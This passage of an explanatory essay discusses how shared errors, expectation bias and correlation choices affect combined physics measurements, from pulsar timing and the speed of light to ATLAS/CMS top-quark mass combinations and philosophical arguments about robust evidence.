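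Each group had used its own noise model for the irregularities in each pulsar and the delays that electrons in space add to radio waves. For the pulsar J1012+5307, the European and American estimates of the slow irregularities differed by more than 3.5 standard deviations. With the same noise model for both, the difference fell to 0.7. Most other disagreements also shrank, though a few persisted or grew. With the common model, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gravitational-wave pattern fell from about 4 to 2.2 in the European data and rose from about 4 to 4.9 in the American data.

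Many of the original disagreements evidently came from modelling choices, and the groups could find this out only because they had observed the same pulsars. This check isn't possible for a pulsar that only one group times. But agreement under a common model is weaker evidence that the model is right, and the consortium said its simplified model might not be ideal for many pulsars.

To avoid counting a pulsar twice, the consortium added to each group's set only the pulsars that the group had not observed. This strengthened the evidence for the pattern. A full combination, which merges all the observations of each pulsar, would get still more out of the data. *The Dawn of Gravitational Wave Astronomy at Light-year Wavelengths* (2025) adds results from a Chinese group, also from June 2023, and from the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa, published in December 2024.

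### When earlier results pull later ones

In 1935 three physicists published a speed of light of 299,774 ± 6 km/s, more precise than any earlier measurement. The next three measurements in the table used a different method but gave similar values, and all four were about 20 km/s too low. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) traces the episode.

| Measurement | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 |
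| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

The first four results have a chi-squared of about 0.13 for three degrees of freedom. If the errors were independent and the uncertainties correct, results would agree that closely about once in 90 times. Their weighted mean is 299,773 ± 5 km/s, about four standard deviations below the modern value of 299,792.458 km/s.

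Raymond Birge, who had recommended 299,776 ± 4 as the standard value in 1942, later offered an explanation. A precise experiment has many faults at first and gives results far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for the faults until the result comes close to that value, and then, Birge wrote, "he stops!" This can happen without cheating, since the experimenter corrects real errors but looks harder for those that push the result away from the accepted value.

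A simple model shows what this does to the data. Suppose a second team would have measured $x_2$ on its own but lets the first result, $x_1$, pull it a fraction $\lambda$ of the way:

$$x_2' = (1-\lambda)\,x_2+\lambda\,x_1,\qquad x_2'-x_1=(1-\lambda)(x_2-x_1)$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the expected chi-squared for two equally precise results falls from 1 to 0.49. The expected value would also be 0.49 for two teams that did not influence each other if both had included a common source of error in their uncertainties and their results had a correlation of 0.51. Close agreement alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the teams influenced each other or shared a source of error.

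A mild pull toward the 1935 value does not explain the later measurements of the speed of light very well. A team whose own data pointed to 299,792 would have published about 299,783 if it had moved halfway to the 1935 value. To end up near 299,771, later teams would have needed an almost complete pull, or errors in the same direction. Anderson and Hüttel both used a Kerr cell, a device that switches light electrically, so their methods may have shared an error. They also published lower numbers, 299,764 and 299,768, and a later correction for the behaviour of light in air brought both closer to the 1935 result. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) attributes the pattern largely to peer pressure, which may be right, but the published numbers do not establish it.

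Engineers helped expose the error in the accepted speed of light. During the Second World War, the British guided bombers with radar signals, and the accepted value gave systematically wrong distances. Surveyors in the United States then found the same problem by comparing radar distances with distances measured on the ground.

### What the historical records can prove

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared published values of fundamental constants with the best modern values. The reported speed of light clustered around one value for years and then jumped to another, often by many error bars, as Jeng recounts in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. For all but one of the other constants Henrion and Fischhoff examined, the results were more scattered than the quoted uncertainties allowed.

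The exception was a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. This ratio should equal one if all the calibrations are right. The results were too close to one, with a 1 in 200 probability of clustering so tightly. The experimenters knew the right answer in advance, so expectation is a plausible cause. But this was only one of several quantities, and overestimated uncertainties would have produced the same effect.

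The Particle Data Group's history plots are well known but easy to misread. They show how the values of some particle properties have changed over the decades, including several that drift or jump. In 1980 the group wrote that the old joke about experimenters who fight their systematic errors until they get the "right" answer "contains a germ of truth". In his lecture notes *Physics 403*, BenZvi argues that measurements scatter around the previous value instead of the world average, and calls this the bandwagon effect.

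But the points on the plots are not individual measurements. The caption of *History plots* (2024) explains that they are the values tabulated in successive editions of the group's review, and these are mostly averages that reuse older data. Averages that share data stay close to each other even if no experimenter has looked at anyone else's result. For equally precise independent measurements, the average of the first $n$ and the average of the first $m$ (with $m$ larger) have a correlation of

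$$\rho=\sqrt{n/m}$$

The average of four results and the average of five have a correlation of 0.89, so one would expect a slow drift even without copying.

Large jumps are better evidence of a problem, because adding data should rarely move an average by several times its uncertainty. One example is η<sub>+−</sub>, which describes a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter in particles called kaons. Its measured values before and after 1973 differ by eight standard deviations, according to Isaac. Something was wrong with one set of measurements, but the jump does not show whether the experimenters had influenced each other or had used the same faulty method.

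Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, studied the question on a larger scale, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. Bailey compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs, dividing each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty.

| Type of measurement | Pairs more than 2σ apart | Pairs more than 5σ apart |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
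| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Expected from independent normal errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

The most relevant evidence here comes from comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected value or each other's results, so expectations cannot bias them toward agreement. These results disagree the most, which fits the idea that expectations make published physics look more consistent than it is. However, many of these comparisons come from chemistry and toxicology, where measurements may be harder. When Bailey looked only at six experienced national laboratories measuring physical standards, extreme disagreements were much rarer.

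Bailey also found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, while medical results show no such effect. He concluded that either expectations or common methods bias the physics results. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, because teams working at the same time also tend to use the same programs and reference values. He also checked BaBar and Belle, two very similar experiments that made more than a third of the recent measurements of stable particles, and found no significant difference in consistency between their results and the others.

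Individual cases give more direct evidence. Around 1915 Samuel Barnett measured a magnetic property of the electron, its g-factor, and got 2.0 and 2.3. The modern value is about 2. Einstein and de Haas, who expected 1, had found 1.02 ± 0.10. After hearing of their result, Barnett repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. He may also have changed his apparatus, but it seems very likely that their result influenced his.

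William Fairbank's group measured electric charges on small niobium spheres and found values very close to −1/3, 0 and +1/3 of the electron's charge, as expected if the spheres carried free quarks. The group then repeated the calculation on the same data with a random offset hidden in them. The charges came out as +0.19 and +0.25, which matched no major theory.

### Which links blind analysis can break

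In a blind analysis, analysts settle their method before they see the result, mainly to keep earlier results from influencing them. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* calls this influence experimenter's bias and argues that nobody can estimate its size. Physicists therefore cannot include it in an uncertainty budget as they would a doubtful calibration, so they have to prevent it.

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the muon's magnetic moment, took unusual steps to keep expectations from influencing its result. Someone outside the collaboration secretly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data by a small amount. Six groups then analysed the data using different statistical methods, each with an additional hidden shift of its own that stayed in place until the group had finished. The collaboration compared the results and decided to publish before it learned the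 true clock rate, which also removed the temptation to withhold an awkward answer.

That last step matters because selection can produce a bandwagon even if every analysis is honest. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) suggests this may have happened in astronomy, where published distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy, clustered around the value from a large Hubble Space Telescope project. Some astronomers may have chosen inputs that led to the expected distance, and some with an odd result may not have submitted a paper.

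Blinding does little about the other links between collaborations, such as a faulty method that a physicist brings from CMS to ATLAS, a working group's recommended cross section or a shared set of pulsars. Bias also returns if analysts who have seen the result search for mistakes only when it looks wrong. A team that reopens its analysis should therefore hide the result again, as BaBar did with its pion measurement.

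## How collaborations estimate the correlation between their errors

To combine results from two experiments, physicists need a correlation coefficient ρ for each source of error the experiments might share. They can seldom measure ρ, because comparing the results does not reveal a shared error. In a few cases they can calculate it from the parts of a calibration that both groups use. More often, people from the two collaborations compare how each group did a step of the analysis, agree on a value, and check how much the combined result would change with a different one.

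### Fifteen measurements of the top quark mass

*Combination of measurements of the top quark mass* uses six measurements from ATLAS and nine from CMS, all from collisions recorded in 2011 and 2012. The two collaborations had divided up their systematic uncertainties differently, so they first sorted them into 25 common categories. Three apply only to CMS. For each of the others, they chose a correlation ρ between the experiments of 0, 0.5 or 0.85. They set none to 1 because the experiments differ in many ways.

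The covariance between an ATLAS measurement $i$ and a CMS measurement $j$ is then a sum over the categories $k$:

$$v_{ij} = \sum_k \rho_k\, s_{ik}\,s_{jk}\,\sigma_{ik}\,\sigma_{jk}$$

Here $\sigma_{ik}$ is the uncertainty that category $k$ adds to measurement $i$. The sign $s_{ik}$ is +1 or −1, because the same error can raise the mass in one analysis and lower it in another. The collaborations put these covariances into the BLUE formula, which gives the weight of each measurement.

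Three of the choices show how they reasoned.

Both groups calibrate their electron and muon measurements with Z bosons and other particles that decay into pairs of electrons or muons. They judged the errors to be uncorrelated (ρ = 0) because each group uses its own events, detector technology and reconstruction algorithms.

ATLAS and CMS assumed a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between their uncertainties from hadronisation, the formation of visible particles from quarks and gluons. ATLAS estimates this uncertainty by replacing Pythia with Herwig, which changes many things at once. CMS separately varies how b quarks turn into particles and how often those particles decay into an electron or muon. The collaborations found no clear way to match the two approaches, but they expected some correlation and chose the middle value. They paired the ATLAS uncertainty with one of the two CMS uncertainties,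 and the result hardly changed when they used the other one instead.

The estimated correlation between the two groups' errors in the energy of b-quark jets is ρ = 0.85. Both groups compare simulations to estimate how differently their detectors respond to b-quark jets, so an error in the simulated jets would probably affect both.

The value of 0.85 affects some pairs of measurements much more than others. In the most precise CMS analysis, which has a total uncertainty of 0.48 GeV, uncertainty in the energy of b-quark jets contributes 0.32 GeV. It contributes 0.30 GeV to one ATLAS analysis of the 2012 data but only 0.03 GeV to another, which measures the b-jet energy relative to other jets in its own events. The b-jet category alone therefore creates a correlation with the CMS analysis of magnitude about 0.20 for the first ATLAS analysis and about 0.02 for the second. Partly for this reason,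 the second ATLAS analysis gets a slightly larger weight than the first (0.17 against 0.16), although its total uncertainty is larger.

The combined mass is 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV, compared with 172.71 ± 0.48 GeV for ATLAS alone and 172.52 ± 0.42 GeV for CMS alone. Treating the two values as independent would give an uncertainty of about 0.32 GeV, so the correlations between the experiments add very little to the combined uncertainty. When the collaborations fitted a separate mass for each experiment, the correlation between the two masses was only 0.15, because much of each experiment's uncertainty is specific to that experiment and the positive and negative contributions to the correlation partly cancel.

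### How much the choice of ρ matters

To test their choices, the collaborations varied one ρ at a time over a range they considered plausible. The table shows eleven of the categories, and its fourth column gives half the difference between the masses at the two ends of the range.

| Source of uncertainty | ρ | Range tested | Shift in the mass (MeV) | Part of the combined uncertainty (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
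| Energy of b-quark jets | 0.85 | 0.5 to 1 | 26 | 0.18 |
| Marking of b-quark jets | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Generator for the hard collision | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | under 1 | 0.08 |
| Absolute jet energy | 0 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Extra radiation | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Electrons and muons | 0 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Spread of measured jet energies | 0 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 5 | 0.05 |
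| Backgrounds estimated from data | 0 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Overlapping collisions | 0.85 | 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Hadronisation | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Proton tables | 0.85 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

The largest shift in the mass was 26 MeV, when ρ was varied for the energy of b-quark jets. The range of ρ scanned for that category is not symmetric around 0.85, and the mass changes linearly with ρ, so lowering ρ to 0.5 would shift the mass by about 36 MeV. That is still only about a tenth of the total uncertainty. No scan changed the total uncertainty by more than 7 MeV.

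This stability is good evidence that the combined value does not depend much on the exact correlations the collaborations chose, but much weaker evidence that the value is right. Changing ρ changes the weights of the fifteen measurements, which cannot move their average far because they agree very well, with a chi-squared of 7.5 for 14 degrees of freedom. The scans would have looked the same if a fault in the simulated b-quark jets had shifted all fifteen by 300 MeV.

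Two other checks moved the result more than any scan did. Some categories contain several sources, such as the ATLAS uncertainties on marking b-quark jets, and the collaborations could not tell whether their joint effect raised or lowered the mass. They assumed that it raised the mass, and assuming the opposite changed the result by up to 41 MeV. The sizes of the systematic uncertainties are also known with limited statistical precision, so the collaborations varied all the sizes at random, sometimes reversing a sign, and repeated the combination many times. The resulting masses had a spread of 63 MeV.

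### Different values from the same two collaborations

A year earlier, ATLAS and CMS had combined their top-quark cross sections from the same years of data in *Combination of inclusive top-quark pair production cross-section measurements* (ATLAS and CMS Collaborations, 2023) and chosen quite different values of ρ.

| Source of uncertainty | ρ in the cross-section combination | ρ in the mass combination |
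|---|---|---|
| Electrons and muons | 0.5 | 0 |
| ATLAS energy scale for b-quark jets | 0 | 0.85 |
| Marking of b-quark jets | 0 | 0.5 |
| Absolute jet energy | 0.5 | 0 |
| Balance between jets in different parts of the detector | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Generators for top-quark pairs | mostly 0.25 or −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Trigger | 0 | 0 |

Some of the differences have good reasons. For the cross section, ATLAS measured how often it marked b-quark jets in the same events it was counting, while CMS relied on separate calibration samples. The categories also do not match exactly, especially for b-quark jets. The difference for electrons and muons is harder to explain. In both cases, the collaborations applied a similar method to separate data from different detectors, but they chose a correlation of 0.5 for the cross section because the methods were similar and 0 for the mass because the data were separate.

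Two joint ATLAS and CMS studies, from 2014 and 2015, provided guidelines for jet energies. They compared the steps of the two jet calibrations and recommended a range of ρ for each step. The range for the absolute jet energy is 0 to 0.5, so the two combinations used its opposite ends. The range for the balance between different parts of the detector is 0.5 to 1.

The value of 0.7 in the table comes from a mathematical limit. ATLAS treated its error in this balance as identical in 2011 and 2012, and CMS treated its errors in the two years as unrelated. If the ATLAS error has a correlation $r$ with each of the CMS errors, then $r^2 + r^2 \le 1$, because two unrelated errors can together account for at most all of the variation in a third. So $r$ cannot exceed 0.71. When Canonero and Cowan recalculated the mass combination, they had to adjust some correlation matrices that were also slightly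 outside what is mathematically possible, with a minimal effect on the result.

Luminosity was the one source for which the collaborations calculated ρ instead of choosing it. They added up the sources that the two scan calibrations have in common, such as the proton counts and the force between the beams. For 2012 these contribute 0.6% of uncertainty at ATLAS and 0.7% at CMS, out of totals of 1.9% and 2.6%. The correlation is therefore

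$$\rho = \frac{0.6\times0.7}{1.9\times2.6} \approx 0.085$$

which they rounded up to 0.1. Where they could not determine the sign of a correlation, they chose the sign that gave the larger total uncertainty. That is a more cautious rule than assuming a positive sign, as they did for the mass.

### Uncertainties that are themselves uncertain

The scans vary ρ but keep the size of each uncertainty fixed. Physicists often know that size only roughly, for example when they estimate it from the difference between two simulations. Canonero and Cowan studied how the mass combination changes if the sizes may also be wrong, an approach they call "errors on errors".

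They describe each size with an extra number, ε. If ε is 0.3, the quoted uncertainty is itself uncertain by 30%. A fit normally penalises an error of $z$ standard deviations in one source by $z^2$. With an uncertain size, the penalty for a source with a single common error becomes

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\right)\ln\!\left(1+2\varepsilon^2z^2\right)$$

For very small ε this is again $z^2$. For ε = 0.5, the penalty for an error of three standard deviations is about 5.1 instead of 9, so the fit allows large errors more readily.

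Canonero and Cowan took the eight largest sources of uncertainty in the mass combination and, one at a time, treated the size of each as itself uncertain. The combined mass never moved by more than 0.1 GeV. Its uncertainty also stayed nearly the same, except when they did this for the energy of b-quark jets. If that energy uncertainty is itself uncertain by about 50%, the uncertainty on the mass grows by about 10%, from 0.33 to roughly 0.36 GeV. A value of 50% is plausible because the energy uncertainty comes from comparing two methods. They did not treat several sources this way at once, and they kept the correlation ρ at 0.85 for b-quark jets throughout.

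They then added an invented sixteenth measurement of 174.5 GeV, well above the others. The ordinary formula gave 172.91 ± 0.29 GeV. The uncertainty shrank even though the measurements now disagreed, because the formula treats every quoted uncertainty as exact. When they treated the new measurement's systematic uncertainty as itself uncertain, the combined result moved back towards its original value and its uncertainty grew by up to 25%.

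The method therefore gives useful protection against a single experiment that has underestimated its errors, but much less against a shared error, because a shared error does not make the results conflict.

### Testing the choice in neutrino experiments

T2K and NOvA had a harder problem with correlated errors, and handled it mainly by testing whether the correlations mattered. Both experiments count how many muon neutrinos from a beam arrive at a distant detector as electron neutrinos. NOvA's neutrinos have an energy of about 2 GeV and travel 810 kilometres, while T2K's have an energy of 0.6 GeV and travel just over a third as far. Each experiment also has a detector near the start of its beam that records neutrinos before they change type, which removes much of the uncertainty about the beam and about how neutrinos interact with nuclei.

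Abubakar and colleagues first looked for common sources of error in the beams and the detectors. Both groups make neutrinos by firing protons at graphite, but at different energies (30 and 120 GeV), and they tune their beam simulations to different outside data. The detectors use different technologies, and each group calibrates its own. The researchers concluded that they did not need to correlate these errors.

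The researchers expected the errors in their neutrino interaction models to be correlated, because the groups often tune these models to the same data. But the two models have almost entirely different parameters, and the researchers found no practical way to match them. The exception was an uncertainty of about 2% on the number of electron neutrino and antineutrino events, which both groups define in the same way. The researchers treated it as fully common to both experiments.

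For the rest, they looked for the parameters that could change the final result most. They took simulated data and, one parameter at a time, supposed that an outside experiment had fixed the parameter at a different value, then compared the effects on the result. They did this for each experiment and each of three quantities: the difference between the squared masses of two neutrino states, the strength of one kind of mixing, and the possible difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter.

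For the last of these, the most influential parameter was the 2% uncertainty that they had already correlated. For the other two, they paired the most influential T2K parameter with the most influential NOvA one, even if there was no physical reason to link them. For the mixing, they paired the energy that neutrons leave in NOvA's detector with a ratio of reaction rates on carbon and oxygen at T2K. They then fitted the simulated data three times, with each pair uncorrelated, fully correlated and fully anticorrelated, meaning that an upward error in one experiment goes with a downward error in the other. The choice of correlation hardly changed the results, even when they increased T2K's energy uncertainty from 2% to 7% for the squared-mass difference.

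Many small errors could still add up to a larger one. The researchers therefore constructed what they called "nightmare" parameters, which imitate a change in the neutrino properties. They made these as large as the statistical uncertainty, which is larger than all the real systematic uncertainties combined. They then simulated data in which both experiments had the same upward error and fitted the data in the same three ways. Ignoring the correlation gave nearly the same answer as including it, but assuming an anticorrelation gave a badly biased one. A fit that assumes opposite errors cannot account for two errors in the same direction, so they appear as a change in the neutrino properties instead.

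The choice made little difference mainly because the experiments have recorded few events. According to Furmanski, Morfín and colleagues (2026), in *NuSTEC Review*, neutrino interactions now add a 3–5% uncertainty to the number of events at the far detector, while the statistical uncertainty is 5–10%. They expect the next experiments, DUNE in the United States and Hyper-Kamiokande in Japan, to reduce the statistical uncertainty to 1–2%.

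The table illustrates this effect by comparing two extremes for a simple average of two event counts, with an interaction uncertainty of 4% in each experiment.

| Statistical uncertainty of each experiment | Average if the interaction errors are unrelated | Average if they are fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (now) | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.5% (next experiments) | 3.0% | 4.1% |

Ignoring a fully shared error would understate the uncertainty by about a tenth now, and by more than a quarter in the next generation of experiments unless physicists reduce the interaction uncertainty first. Abubakar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the present data and models.

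They also tested for errors that their list of parameters did not cover. They simulated data for both experiments with one group's interaction model, then with the other's, and with several alternatives. They required that the result move by less than half its systematic uncertainty and that its error range change by no more than 10%, and every case passed. A later T2K analysis failed a similar test with a different model of the nucleus, and T2K widened its range for the squared-mass difference. The researchers estimate that this model would not have exceeded their limits in the joint analysis.

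### One fit instead of two

T2K and NOvA fitted all their events together. Neither group's software could read the other's data, so each group packaged its program for the other to run without rewriting it. The mass combination instead used only the final value and the list of uncertainties from each of the fifteen analyses.

Tsaklidis, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SysVar*, showed that the two approaches can give different answers. SysVar is a program that calculates how an uncertain correction changes the simulated distributions that physicists fit to their data. The team simulated a combination of results from two experiments, LHCb and Belle II. The experiments measured, in two kinds of decay, how often a particle containing a b quark decays into a tau compared with a lighter lepton. Both experiments relied on the same three background decay rates, whose uncertainties were partly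 correlated with each other.

The conventional method fits each experiment separately and averages the results, treating the shared uncertainty as fully correlated (ρ = 1). The alternative is to fit both experiments together, using the same background rates for both. For one of the two decays, the joint fit gave a value about 4% lower than the conventional average, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. For the other, the two methods differed by less than 0.5%.

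Each separate fit can adjust the background to suit its own data, so one may give a higher rate and the other a lower one, even though the true rate is the same for both. Setting the correlation ρ to 1 afterwards changes the uncertainty and the weights, but it does not undo those conflicting adjustments. In a single fit, each experiment's data also help correct the background estimate for the other.

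Tsaklidis and colleagues used one simulated data set and call the comparison illustrative, so the 4% can't be used to estimate the typical size of the effect. The comparison does show that setting ρ = 1 between two final results is not equivalent to including a common source in the fit.

They also found that setting correlations to zero is not necessarily cautious. In a second example, physicists measure a correction separately for two momentum ranges, and the two errors are unrelated. Every part of the fitted distribution contains events from both ranges, so the errors in its parts are still strongly correlated.

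ATLAS and CMS combined their cross sections with a program called Convino because the BLUE method cannot account for correlations among CMS's systematic uncertainties. These correlations arose because CMS had let its data adjust the uncertainties. Convino includes them, and it needs more information than a list of uncertainties but less than a full joint fit.

### Sources that nobody listed

In the early 2000s, a joint working group combined 194 measurements of the strength of the strong force from the four LEP collaborations. The collaborations did not supply the correlations between these measurements, so the group had to estimate them itself, as Matthew Ford, a member of OPAL, describes in his 2004 thesis, *Studies of event shape observables with the OPAL detector at LEP*.

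Ford treated the experimental systematic uncertainties as covering unknown biases that are "largely unique to a specific experiment or analysis". On that view, the correlation between two collaborations' experimental errors should be close to zero. The group could not check the sizes of these uncertainties. ALEPH's were consistently smaller than the other experiments', and for some quantities OPAL's were at least four times as large. The group considered this unjustified, so it assigned every experiment the average uncertainty to keep ALEPH from getting too much weight.

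Ford's assumption is reasonable for most detector faults. But all four LEP experiments had mismeasured their luminosity because the beams focused the scattered electrons, an effect nobody knew about in 2004. This error affected the measured number of neutrino types, but not Ford's own combination, which used the shapes of distributions rather than their absolute rates. No choice of ρ could have accounted for it, because the collaborations had assigned it no uncertainty for ρ to multiply.

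Collaborations sometimes include a common source of error but underestimate its size. ATLAS and CMS counted the simulation of the force between the LHC's beams among the common sources of error in their luminosity, and allowed a total of 0.6% to 0.7% for all the common sources in 2012. If that simulation used the approximation that Balagura later found to be wrong by about 1%, the allowance was too low, and so was the calculated ρ. Adding a common uncertainty of 1% would raise ρ from 0.085 to about 0.24, close to the highest value the collaborations tried.

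A similar case occurs in measurements of the top quark mass. When a quark from a top decay radiates several gluons, the event generator must assign the recoil to another particle. Theorists later pointed out that this choice affects how much energy lands outside the b-quark jet. Pythia 6, which both collaborations used for their main simulations, has only one option, so the analysts could not have found the effect by changing its settings.

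Pythia 8 has more options than Pythia 6, and tests with it suggested that an ambiguity in Pythia 6 affects the jet energy by about 70% of the uncertainty already assigned to b-quark jets. The collaborations added an extra uncertainty of that size to every analysis and repeated the combination. The mass rose by 35 MeV, and its uncertainty rose by 20 MeV to about 0.35 GeV. They could do this only because someone had found the ambiguity. Any similar fault in Pythia 6 that nobody has suggested is not in any of the 25 categories, so varying their values of ρ cannot reveal it.

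## What agreement between partly dependent experiments proves

Physicists use correlation coefficients to calculate the uncertainty on a combined result. They also use agreement between experiments more loosely, as a reason to believe that a particle exists or that a surprising measurement is right. Philosophers call a result robust if several different methods produce it, and they disagree about how much robustness proves.

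### The coincidence argument

The usual argument is that when two different methods agree, the result is probably true, because it would be an unlikely accident for both to go wrong in the same way.

Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that if biologists see the same structure in a cell with different kinds of microscope, it is unlikely to be an artefact, because the instruments rely on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, quote this passage alongside one by Wesley Salmon about the many ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Salmon thought the agreement among these measurements would be miraculous if matter did not consist of molecules and atoms.

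William Wimsatt gave the argument a formula, which Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* sets out and then criticises. If each of $n$ methods has a probability $p_0$ of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that they all mislead us is $p_0^n$. With $p_0 = 0.1$, three methods would all mislead us one time in a thousand.

The formula is correct, but it assumes independence. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both light and electron microscopes, and biochemists purified it and tested it in several species. Most biologists now think sample preparation created it. The microscopes used unrelated physics, but the samples had first gone through a shared preparation technique. Stegenga and Menon call such a shared step an inferential bottleneck.

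In 2003 four experiments reported a particle, the Θ<sup>+</sup>, made of four quarks and an antiquark, each with a significance of 4 to 5 standard deviations. Six more experiments reported evidence for it over the next couple of years. Then experiments with many more events found nothing, including one that repeated an earlier measurement with the same reaction and beam energy. Junk and Lyons conclude that the particle does not exist. A fluctuation of 4 standard deviations should happen about once in 30,000 tries, so ten independent false alarms would be practically impossible. Junk and Lyons suggest that the experimenters had estimated their backgrounds poorly, or had chosen their events and the peak's position after seeing the data. Such habits of analysis were common, and using separate detectors did not prevent them.

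Relying on a shared input weakens an argument without making its conclusion false. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA passes inherited traits between bacteria. Critics objected that all six relied on the same purified samples, which could have contained up to 5% protein undetected. The conclusion was correct even though the objection was fair.

### Two experiments and a common fault

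Even if agreement is unlikely to be an accident, whether the claim is probably true also depends on how plausible it was to begin with. Bayes' theorem accounts for this by multiplying the prior odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose physicists give a proposed particle a 10% chance of existing, or odds of 1 to 9. Each experiment always finds the particle if it exists and falsely reports it 5% of the time if it doesn't. A confirmation is then 20 times as probable if the particle exists, so the odds become 20 to 9, or 69%. If false alarms are independent, a second confirmation multiplies the odds by 20 again, raising them to 400 to 9, or 97.8%.

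Now suppose that 1 of those 5 percentage points comes from a fault in something that all the experiments share, such as an event generator. If the fault is present and the particle does not exist, every experiment will report it anyway. The probability that $n$ experiments all confirm a false claim is then

$$P_n = c + (1-c)\,g^n$$

where $c = 0.01$ is the probability of the common fault and $g$ is each experiment's false-alarm rate without it. Keeping the total rate for one experiment at 5% requires $g \approx 0.040$. For two experiments $P_2$ is 0.0116, compared with 0.0025 if the false alarms were independent. The likelihood ratio falls from 400 to 86, and the probability that the particle exists falls from 97.8% to 90.5%.

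| Number of confirmations | No common fault | Common fault with probability 0.1% | Common fault with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 99.1% | 91.7% |

As $n$ grows, $g^n$ vanishes but $c$ remains, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed $1/c$, here 100. If physicists had initially given the particle a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, no number of experiments with this common fault could have raised that above about 9%. Correlated errors limit the precision of an average in much the same way.

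In this example, the second confirmation still reduces doubt a lot, but counting later ones at full value leads to overconfidence. A physicist who ignored the common fault would put the remaining doubt after three confirmations at 0.1%, when it should be about 8%.

After two confirmations, the 9.5% chance that the particle does not exist consists of 8.1% for the common fault and about 1.3% for two separate false alarms. A third confirmation from an experiment with the same fault can reduce only the 1.3%. One from an experiment without that fault would raise the probability that the particle exists from 90.5% to 99.5%, even if the experiment resembled the first two in every other way. The numbers are invented, and in practice physicists rarely know $c$.

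### What has to be independent

Hacking and Salmon had in mind methods that use different materials or theories. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence and point out that multiplying likelihood ratios requires a different condition, conditional probabilistic independence. Under this condition, learning of one confirmation would not change the probability of the other for someone who already knew whether the claim was true. The common fault violates this condition because, if the particle does not exist, one false report suggests that the fault is present and so makes a second more likely.

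Methods with nothing physical in common can also violate the condition. In one of Stegenga and Menon's examples, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the others. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower it to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, but use it to show that using different instruments does not by itself guarantee stronger evidence. If the condition holds, a second confirmation always adds some support, though not enough to justify talk of miracles. Experimenters are seldom in a position to know that it holds.

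Stegenga and Menon also consider a shared theory harmless if it is practically certain, as wave optics is. The LEP experiments suggest that a shared calculation based on such a theory can still be incomplete. All four relied on electromagnetism, which nobody doubted, but their luminosity calculations left out the force of the oncoming beam.

Sylvia Culp, whom Stegenga and Menon quote, requires that the methods not all rely on the same theoretical assumptions to interpret their raw data. As worded, this is fairly easy to satisfy, because one method with different assumptions is enough. The Bayesian example supports this condition, since a single experiment without the common fault removed most of the remaining doubt.

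Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, separates the strength of evidence from its security. Strength is how well the data support a claim if all the background assumptions are right, and security is how well the claim survives if one of them is wrong. If two experiments rest on different assumptions, the failure of one assumption destroys only part of the evidence. This protection does not extend to assumptions they share. Staley imagines two particle detectors built on entirely different principles behind the same shielding. If stray particles get through the shielding, both detectors will respond at the same moment, and physicists will mistake the coincidence for a real signal.

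Staley's remedy is to check how often the methods agree when there is nothing to find, which he calls discriminant validation. His main example is the evidence for the top quark that CDF published in 1994. Part of that evidence was six collisions in which a program had identified a jet from a b quark. CDF ran two other programs on the same collisions. All three programs used the same silicon detector, so they were far from independent, but they made different assumptions about how to recognise a b quark.

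CDF measured how often its three programs for identifying b quarks made the same mistake. In a control sample, at least one of the other two programs repeated about 20% of the first program's false identifications. For simulated b quarks, at least one of them agreed with the first about 75% of the time. In the real data, the first program made six identifications, and at least one of the others agreed on five. If all six had been mistakes, CDF would have expected agreement on about one, and agreement on five or more would happen only about once in 600 cases. This is good evidence that the first program had found real b quarks. It is much weaker evidence that they came from top quarks, because all three programs would also identify b quarks from other processes.

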